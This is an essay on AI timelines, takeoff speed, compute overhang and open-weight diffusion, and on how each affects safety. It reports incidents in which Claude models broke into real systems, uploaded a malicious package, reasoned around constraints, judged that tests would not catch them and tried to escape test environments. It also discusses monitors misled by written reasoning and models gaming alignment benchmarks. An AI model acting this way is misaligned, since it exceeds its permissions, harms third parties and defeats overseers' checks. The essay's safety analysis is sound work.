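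The other reason is that both may depend on how easy it is to find improvements in AI. If improvements are easy to find, researchers will automate their own work sooner, and the AI that takes over that work will also improve faster. If they are hard to find, both stages will take longer.

Spending more on chips does not change how easy AI is to improve. Someone who wants to speed AI up could therefore accept that short timelines usually go with fast takeoffs and still argue that early spending makes the takeoff slower than it would otherwise have been. The point about software is harder for them to answer, because an early takeoff, whatever its cause, begins before AI can do much of the slow physical work.

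In Gan's model, the software loop depends little on spare chips. The pace of progress rises about 28-fold over an 18-month takeoff. Growing compute accounts for a factor of 2.8 and better AI for a factor of 10, so progress would still speed up tenfold with no new chips. Even if Altman is right that an early arrival leaves less overhang, the takeoff could still be fast.

The difficulty of doing research in parallel may also limit the software loop. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that do the same work produce little more than one team. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have to divide problems among them and combine the results, and some steps would have to wait for others. This would slow a software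 takeoff on any timeline. It also makes a sudden jump in available chips less dangerous, because adding copies of an AI does not speed up discovery proportionally.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the software loop is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they examined data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

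The estimate is fragile. Depending on how METR analysed the test scores, progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rivals go faster, so outsiders cannot check it.

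If the doubling is real, people at Anthropic must be working much more than twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026) estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so doubling the overall pace of progress means finding better methods two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which brings Cotra's guess to about tenfold, as if researchers lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

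Others think much of the acceleration came from additional compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli's formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone would make progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both would make it four times as fast. Once Tadepalli counts the extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half.

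If Tadepalli is right, the software loop needs a growing supply of chips. A company with spare chips could then speed up suddenly, and a limit on research compute would hold it back. If AI's own contribution is as large as METR guesses, a jump would need fewer spare chips, and the limit would do less to slow it.

Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

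In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

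Both statements may be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster schedule of releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. Still, one leading company measured no acceleration a few weeks before METR estimated a doubling at another, so it is too early to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

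### How much spare compute is left?

Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year matches Gan's assumption of a doubling every six months. Little of this compute sits idle. In Larsen and Dean's example the company leaves 7 per cent of its chips unused, and Second Thoughts describes the first half of 2026 as a move from overhang to shortage. The leading companies could still grow by taking over chips that others use, since most of the world's AI chips are outside the specialist AI companies. A company close to automating research could afford to outbid many of the other users.

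Growth in compute may slow before 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the largest data centres take years to build. Meta expects its Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If compute were doubling only once a year by 2030, it would grow 2.8-fold during an 18-month takeoff starting then, compared with eightfold at today's rate.

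This weakens Altman's claim when the choice is between 2027 and 2030. A takeoff in 2027 would start with fewer chips, but while companies are adding them unusually fast. A takeoff in 2030 would start with many more chips and gain less from new supply. Which would be more abrupt depends on how much AI can do with the chips it already has, and nobody has measured that.

### Would earlier investment have smoothed progress?

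Paul Christiano made the best argument for using up an overhang early, in a 2023 online comment. He thought the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further progress would then have been slower, because companies would already have found the easy improvements and moved on to expensive training runs. People would have had longer to respond to the risk and to do useful safety research.

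The reasoning is that faster progress now partly replaces progress later. Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the final milestone forward by only about half a year, since chips, investment and training new researchers also take time. Slower progress later would give back the other half year, at a point when Christiano considers time more valuable.

Researchers at AI Impacts looked at data on AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slows progress afterwards, though they called the work very preliminary. Christiano's critics also doubted that today's approach to AI was inevitable. They argued that if GPT-3 had never drawn attention to simply making models bigger, the field might have settled on a safer approach, so building GPT-3 earlier could have locked in a dangerous one.

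Christiano thought faster progress probably switched from helping to hurting around the time of GPT-3, and that by 2023 it was probably harmful, though less so than it appeared. The argument for speeding up is even weaker in 2026, because investors have already paid for the scaling that Christiano wished had started sooner, and companies are short of chips. It may show that the world should have started scaling earlier, but it gives little reason to hurry now.

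### Altman's chip plans

In 2024 it emerged that Altman hoped to raise money for chip factories, reportedly as much as $7 trillion. Critics thought this contradicted the overhang argument, because new factories would make compute more abundant.

Altman's defenders replied that chips are dangerous only when they pile up unused. If each new chip goes straight into an AI data centre, developers see the effects at every step and can correct mistakes before the next. They contrasted this with a world that ignores AI for twenty years while chips get cheaper, until somebody trains a dangerous system for very little money. One defender who works on AI chips added that these chips are specialised and might not suit a very different and more powerful kind of AI.

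The defence works for buying existing chips, which uses up an overhang, but much less well for building new factories, which makes compute grow faster. In Gan's model, if compute doubled every four months instead of every six, takeoff would last about 15 months instead of 18, even with every chip in constant use. More chips would also be available to anyone who later discovered a more efficient method.

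One critic used two extreme cases to test the broader claim that anything that brings AI sooner also slows takeoff. If a century of scientific and economic progress happened overnight, powerful AI would exist by morning, and takeoff could hardly be faster. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then picked up where they left off, AI would arrive twenty years later, but takeoff would be no faster or slower. Acceleration can therefore slow takeoff only if something else remains scarce enough to hold AI back. For Altman in 2023, that was compute, but by 2025 OpenAI had secured deals for up to $1.5 trillion of it.

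## Does safety research gain or lose when the timeline shortens?

Even if an early start made takeoff longer, safety researchers would benefit only if a month of work close to powerful AI achieved more than a month long before it. Supporters of short timelines think it would, because researchers who work later can study the dangerous systems themselves instead of guessing what they will be like. They also have a better idea of which methods matter, and more capable AI to help them. One commenter under *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argued that alignment research was essentially stuck before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

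### When the trade pays

Early months are those before AI can fully automate AI research, and late months are those during takeoff. If a faster pace removes *E* early months and adds *L* late ones, and one late month is worth *v* early months of safety research, then safety research gains when *vL* > *E*.

Suppose researchers have 36 early months and 12 late ones, and a faster pace would cost 12 early months and add 3 late ones. The trade then pays if a late month is worth more than four early ones. These invented figures show how easily the result changes:

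| | Early months | Late months | Value of a late month | Total, in early months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 36 | 12 | 5 | 96 |
| Faster pace, longer takeoff | 24 | 15 | 5 | 99 |
| Faster pace, longer takeoff, weaker foundations | 24 | 15 | 4.5 | 91.5 |
| Faster pace, same takeoff | 24 | 12 | 5 | 84 |

If a late month is worth five early ones, safety research gains slightly from the shorter timeline. But if having a year less to develop ideas leaves researchers with fewer worth testing when takeoff begins, each late month might be worth only 4.5 early ones, and safety research would lose overall. The loss would be larger if the shorter timeline doesn't lengthen takeoff, which is quite possible given Forethought's reasons for expecting short timelines and fast takeoffs to go together.

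Gan's model gives less arbitrary numbers for the reverse trade. A 12-month pause in capability research before takeoff adds 12 early months and shortens takeoff by 6.8 months. Counting only time, the pause is worthwhile if a late month is worth less than about 1.8 early ones. If compute stops growing too, the pause doesn't shorten takeoff. One commenter guesses that late time is worth ten times as much for alignment research, in which case a pause during which compute keeps growing would be a clear mistake. But the relative value of late time probably varies a lot between kinds of work.

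### What only late research can find

Some safety research is impossible until capable models exist. For example, on 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

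The investigators reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When the new evidence made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody could have run this experiment in 2020, because no model then could work alone on a task for the ten hours or more that each run lasted.

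The same investigation shows how much calendar time late research needs. One of the incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after building Mythos 5. In July the company had described the other three as closer to operational failures. Anthropic took about six more weeks to conclude that the models had been misaligned, and it still could not find the root cause of the reasoning that worried it most. METR's independent investigation has an initial term of eight weeks. In a takeoff of 9 to 18 months, researchers could complete four to nine investigations of that length one after another, while the models kept changing.

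### Safety research done by AI

The largest promised benefit of time late in AI development is AI that does safety research itself. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* gives an optimistic account in which people build an assistant that can help solve alignment, which is much easier than solving it themselves, and then check the assistant's work, which is easier than doing it. In this account, each generation helps align the next, so no assistant ever has to be much more powerful than the models people already trust.

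Checking the results is the weakest part of using AI for safety research. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, where a clear test shows whether the answer is right, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Much capability research has such a test, such as measuring whether a training method is faster. It is much harder to measure whether a model will stay trustworthy once it has real power. AI may therefore speed up capability research first, and safety would then fall further behind in the late months.

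Anthropic's training records give another reason for caution. An automated classifier flagged roughly 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes because the model noticed a constraint and then reasoned its way around it. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model concluded that the tests would not catch what it was doing, and in about 10 per cent it explained away a failure. These cases were mild, but an assistant with such habits could give researchers a safety result that only looks finished.

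If advanced AI arrives early, a larger share of automated research might at least go to safety. One reader of an essay on last-minute safety work imagined three leading companies, one of which works mainly on safety, so that about a third of automated research goes to alignment. If five less careful companies joined them two years later, the share would fall to an eighth. A decline is plausible, but a third is far too high. Gan, for example, assumes that companies give 5 per cent of their compute to safety research, and Anthropic builds frontier models, as its rivals do.

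Forethought expects safety research to benefit more from AI labour if timelines are longer. Once an AI can do a job, an organisation can run as many copies as it can pay for, without recruiting or training anyone. But this helps only if there is a long enough period when AI is about as capable as human researchers and still under control. Forethought expects this period to be short if AI research is fully automated in 2027, and longer if that happens in 2045.

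### The endgame criticism

The essay those readers were discussing, *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), is the best-known criticism of relying on late research. Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean work that people could not or did not do until just before, or even after, someone has AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Byrnes accepts that some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can check the final code before it exists, but argues that it is a mistake to hurry towards the endgame to start it. Byrnes compares hurrying to putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years. The endgame would come anyway, and the researchers would have lost years of work.

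One reader objected that hardly anyone holds the view Byrnes was attacking. Byrnes then added a more careful version of the argument, in which the endgame goes better if it comes sooner, for instance because there is less spare compute. Hibernation is not a fair comparison for this version, because waiting would make the endgame go worse. Byrnes still rejected the argument because it depends on guessing which obstacles developers will meet and in what order. More knowledge of the brain, for example, might shorten the endgame or just make it start earlier.

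Byrnes's other objections are harder to answer. People in the endgame will have better information but very little time, because a less careful developer may be close behind. Conceptual research, which works out what the problem is before anyone can solve it, is especially likely to be serial work that extra staff cannot speed up. Good ideas also take time to gain general acceptance. Evolution and plate tectonics took so long partly because the last opponents had to die or retire first. And if researchers discover late that their whole approach is wrong, they will not have time to start again.

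Training people also takes time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Three more years at that rate would make it 1.3 to 2 times as large. On a 2027 timeline, Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money, because new projects would not have time to hire and train staff. Experienced researchers can still do a lot in a year, so it recommends that those who can start immediately focus on short timelines.

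Early work probably has a limit too. Another reader of the essay, who agreed with Byrnes, thought that alignment research would eventually have stalled if AI had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, but that in 2023 the field was still very far from stalling and had plenty to do without stronger models.

Byrnes also warns that a researcher who sees a dangerous behaviour may not know how to remove it, and that a hurried fix might only make a deceptive model better at avoiding detection. Anthropic's incidents show how hard it is to tell whether a behaviour has been removed or only hidden. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in most runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. The newer models took such actions only when they stated, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so the test cannot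 show what they would do if they believed the surroundings were real.

This improvement is more credible than most because Anthropic had not been tracking the behaviour closely, so it is unlikely to have trained the models to pass this test. Anthropic now routinely uses these scenarios in testing before release, so better scores in future will be weaker evidence of real improvement. Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks.

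### If the late months have already begun

Byrnes thought in 2023 that the endgame probably hadn't started yet, but that it might have. That possibility is much more serious now that METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

If the late months have already begun, giving up early months can no longer gain more of them. Someone who believes late months are worth ten times as much as early ones should then want to slow down now, because each month of delay adds another late month, unless chips pile up in the meantime. Clymer made a similar argument in 2023, when it was easier to dispute.

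Companies have shown that they will take some of this time. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, after the summer's incidents. But people close to the work doubt that companies will take enough. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Benton thinks the world needs far more preparation before AI agents become smarter than any human.

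### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic's six-week training delay was also meant to gain time late in the timeline. On 1 December, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model's estimate is slightly too low.

Six weeks is how much later one training run starts, while two to three days is how much later AI reaches a dangerous level. The second figure is smaller because research towards that level continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep testing new methods with the models and chips they already have. The delayed run can use whatever they discover in those six weeks, so the new model arrives later but may be better. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime.

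That loss can be small. Suppose research with the old model goes at 94 per cent of the pace it would reach with the new one. In 42 days, the staff would do work that would take 39.5 days with the new model, so the delay would set them back about two and a half days. At 80 per cent of the pace, it would set them back about eight days. These percentages are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but they show how a long delay to one run can delay the whole programme only slightly.

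The relevant figure depends on the safeguard. Anthropic gains six weeks for the security and alignment work it wants to do before it trains the new model, but someone working on how to align superintelligent AI gains only two or three days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland doubts that researchers will confidently solve this problem within a year or two, even if AI speeds up safety research, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

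### Are today's models unusually easy to align?

Advanced AI arriving early might also help because companies now build AI from language models. Researchers used to expect that advanced AI would come from agents trained from scratch in games. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2023, argued that such agents would know little about human values. Developers would have had to design a goal for them and teach them what people care about. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they start with much of that knowledge, and Leike thought their goals were quite easy to change.

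If superintelligent AI comes soon, it is more likely to come from today's methods. That is an advantage of a short timeline if those methods are safer than whatever replaces them. Forethought compares today's models with an AI trained only to win at the strategy video game StarCraft. Such an AI would be much harder to teach human goals. Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so people can often see why a model did something. A later kind of AI might reason in a form that nobody can read.

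A model can learn what people value and still not act on it. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then found reasons to do it in a business simulation. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

The methods have also changed since Leike made his argument, which relied partly on language models not being agents that pursue their own goals after the first stage of training. Companies now use reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that can work for hours, and that training can also teach them to cheat. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating for rewards. That version carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models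 did. Changes in how companies use today's methods can therefore make them less safe, even if no one invents a new kind of AI.

The incidents do support the optimists in some ways. The models kept to the tasks they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns when the investigators added signs that it had no permission. Adding more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning, Anthropic's term for interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. But progress from one model to the next was uneven:

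| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the simulated incident | Tried to leave a closed test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models clearly improved on Mythos 5, but they took severely harmful actions somewhat more often than the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking, because the results depend on how an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, if today's methods made alignment easy, it is hard to see why one generation would be so much worse than the last, or why the company's pre-release checks would have missed the problem.

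### Readable reasoning can mislead

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents, in July, relied on what Claude had written about its surroundings. The company later admitted it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis alone. When the investigators showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. At least one of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the incident because it too would have accepted the model's written reasoning.

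Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic also gave Congress the first explanation. According to the critic, Anthropic sent a letter attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked it back.

Readable reasoning was still useful. The investigators found places where Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet and wrote that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated, which helped to show that it was not just confused. Without readable reasoning, they would have had only its actions and evidence from its internal workings, which was weak here. Losing it would make investigations like this harder, but people who rely on it alone can be fooled.

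### Why the current risk is low

METR reviewed Anthropic's case that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

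This is poor evidence that today's models are easy to align. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whether or not its training worked, but it loses that protection as it becomes more capable. On a shorter timeline, this happens sooner. It may also be hard to anticipate, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

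A better argument for AI arriving before the methods change is that experience with earlier models would still apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on such experience to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current models. The experience is more relevant when a new model resembles the old ones, and much of it would be useless for a very different kind of AI. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, so past experience could mislead even if the methods stayed the same.

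Forethought accepts that today's methods may be safe but still thinks the overall risk of an AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines, because more people would be working on the problem, they would know more, and takeoff would probably be slower. The possible safety of today's methods is also a weaker argument for short timelines when the choice is between 2027 and 2030, since nobody knows whether a less readable kind of AI will replace current models by 2030. Companies could adopt one in 2027 if it performed better. They could also agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, which would preserve that advantage without shortening the timeline.

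## Do dangerous capabilities spread less if advanced AI arrives sooner?

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the first developer to other companies, states and individuals, any of whom might misuse it or lose control of it. Once many of them have equally powerful models, even a well-behaved model from the first developer offers limited protection. Advocates of short timelines argue that if the most powerful AI came soon, few people would have dangerous models by then, and armies and industries would not yet depend on AI. The world would also spend fewer years exposed to the misuse of AI that is dangerous but not yet superintelligent.

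According to Forethought, early AI could raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic before superintelligent AI can develop and deploy defences. War between great powers may also be especially likely in this period. It might become less likely once one country has an unchallengeable lead or several countries use AI to agree on a stable division of power. These are state risks, which add up over time, so a shorter wait for superintelligent AI means less total risk, provided that AI is itself safe.

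### How far behind are open-weight models?

Diffusion is easiest to measure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a model is released, its developer can't recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards. To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers take an open model's test score and find when a closed model first reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date, because it grows until the next open model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November.

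The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

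Government testers found a similar lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four months on short tasks and just under seven on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February.

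Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks models can complete.

| Date | Measured by | Kind of ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
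| Mid-2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

The lag has no clear trend. Raschka's figures, which begin in May 2024, put it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 at its release that year, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 175 days for Ergo this month. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaked near 10 months in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. The two analyses used different tests, and a single strong release can change the estimate by months.

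The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka also points out that companies may have a private model that reaches a given score well before they release one that does. But someone who steals a model's weights gets that model with no lag.

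The cost of doing a given task with AI also falls quickly. AISI compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models could always solve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. In a stronger pair, the cost fell only from $15.17 to $6.12 in four months. The larger drop is a little misleading, because DeepSeek's model did much worse than Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack on a company network. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release. So a capability that needs a data centre at first may soon run on a home computer, where no company can monitor it.

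### What a few months' lag means for exposure

Suppose a dangerous capability appears in a closed model today, becomes public after the usual lag, and stays dangerous until much stronger AI can defend against it. The public is then exposed for the time it takes that stronger AI to arrive, minus the lag.

| Lag | Stronger AI in 1 year | In 4 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months exposed | 45 months | 117 months |
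| 7 months | 5 months exposed | 41 months | 113 months |

Lengthening the lag from three months to seven cuts exposure by almost half on a one-year timeline, but by only about 3 per cent on a ten-year timeline. Keeping weights closed for a few extra months is therefore a serious safeguard only if the timeline is short.

Unlike the hope for fewer frontier developers, this advantage also applies to the choice between 2027 and 2030. Arrival in 2027 would mean three fewer years of exposure if everything else in the example held, but some of it probably doesn't.

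The example assumes that the danger has already appeared. That is true of some cyber abilities, but perhaps not of the worst biological ones. If faster progress brings a dangerous biological model forward from 2029 to 2027, and the AI that can defend against it from 2032 to 2030, the world is still exposed for three years. Faster progress shortens the exposure only if it brings the defense forward by more than the danger.

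The example also assumes that exposure ends when the stronger AI arrives. In a slow takeoff, exposure would last much longer, because AI that can automate research in 2027 might take years to produce working defences. If AI fully automates research in 2027 but far exceeds human ability only in 2033, people could misuse open models for most of six years. This is a problem for the case made by Altman and others, who wanted a short timeline with a slow takeoff. Someone who mainly wants to shorten exposure should want a fast takeoff, which is worse for almost every other safeguard.

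A short timeline also does little to reduce the number of people with powerful models on the day AI can automate research. If open models continue to lag by around five months, they will be that far behind whether that day comes in 2027 or 2045. Anyone could then download a model able to automate AI research about five months into an 18-month takeoff, unless developers stopped publishing weights.

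A faster takeoff would make the same lag between closed and open models matter more. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the doubling time fell to two months during takeoff and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 4.6. The first developer would then have a much larger advantage over people with open models, which would reduce the danger of misuse by outsiders but increase the danger that the developer abuses its power.

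Mozilla's fit also shows open models doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would close the gap in about eleven months, but it is too early to expect this because the average lag Epoch AI reports has not shrunk in the past year.

### McAleese's break-even rule

Building superintelligent AI sooner reduces overall risk only if less exposure to other dangers beforehand outweighs the added danger of being less prepared. McAleese (2022) estimated both in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent.

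McAleese estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a figure between the 90 per cent or more that might have applied with no alignment research and the 10 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord had estimated for the whole century, assuming a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe. He then guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, which amounts to assuming that the problem takes about fifty years to solve.

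By this reasoning, delay is better than speed only if a year without superintelligence adds less than about 1 per cent of other existential risk.

McAleese uses Ord's estimates for the other risks. Ord puts the risk per century at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Together with other environmental damage and natural pandemics, these dangers add about 0.003 per cent of risk a year, roughly 300 times less than the risk a year of alignment research removes. McAleese calculates that if these were the only other risks, the world could wait a thousand years for AI without adding much risk.

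Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe this century. Adding two other categories of human-made risk brings the total to about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. McAleese considers these other risks the strongest argument for developing AI sooner. If superintelligence came first, people would face only the danger from AI, and a safe superintelligence could then guide them through the other technologies. If it came last, they would have to face the other dangers without its help before facing the danger from AI. McAleese calls this strategy "reordering" and warns that it also leaves less time for alignment research.

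The similarity of the two totals makes the argument look stronger than it is. The break-even rule depends on yearly risk, and a risk of 8 per cent spread evenly over a century is about 0.09 per cent a year, which is eleven times too small to justify speeding up AI. Developing advanced AI before other dangerous technologies helps only if most of the danger from those technologies falls in the next few years.

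The rule is also slightly too generous to speed. Another catastrophe makes a difference only if AI would otherwise have gone well, which at first is only half the time. If the AI risk starts at *p* and falls by *g* a year over a wait of *T* years, the earlier formula for state and step risk becomes

(1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *p* + *gT*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the total chance of catastrophe as long as *r*, the yearly risk from everything else, is below about *g*/(1 − *p* + *gT*). With McAleese's figures, this limit starts at 2 per cent a year and falls towards 1 per cent as AI becomes safer. The table below gives the total chance for several sets of inputs, with columns for advanced AI arriving at about the end of 2027, 2030 and 2045. The starting AI risk is the risk if it arrived today.

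| AI risk today, and its yearly fall | Other risk per year | 1-year wait | 4-year wait | 19-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 1 point | 0.09% | 49.0% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| 50%, 1 point | 1% | 49.5% | 48.1% | 43.0% |
| 50%, 1 point | 3% | 50.5% | 52.2% | 61.3% |
| 10%, 0.1 points | 0.09% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| 10%, 0.1 points | 0.3% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 13.2% |

Waiting is better with McAleese's own inputs, in the first row. Getting AI sooner is better in the third row, but only because the yearly risk from everything else is more than thirty times higher. In the fourth row, the timing hardly matters. In the last row, sooner is better even with a modest risk from everything else, because AI is already fairly safe and research improves it only slowly. So someone who is relaxed about AI and worried about biology can consistently want AI soon, while someone who thinks AI is the main danger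 should want to wait.

All these inputs are guesses. McAleese says his own estimates are very uncertain, and he aims only to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The estimates of 50 per cent and one point a year date from 2022, when the field was much smaller and nobody had studied a model that could work alone for hours. The straight line is also a simplification. McAleese thinks alignment research may bring diminishing returns, and at some point another year of it would gain less than the world loses to other risks.

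As a rough check, Forethought's two authors guess that the chance of a catastrophe other than AI takeover, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, is 3 and 1.5 per cent respectively if AI research is fully automated in 2027. Their guesses for 2035 are 4 and 3 per cent. Eight more years therefore add 1 to 1.5 percentage points, or less than 0.2 points a year. That is higher than Ord's average but well below McAleese's one point, so waiting is better on these numbers. The authors call their numbers "illegible guesses", so this compares one set of guesses with another.

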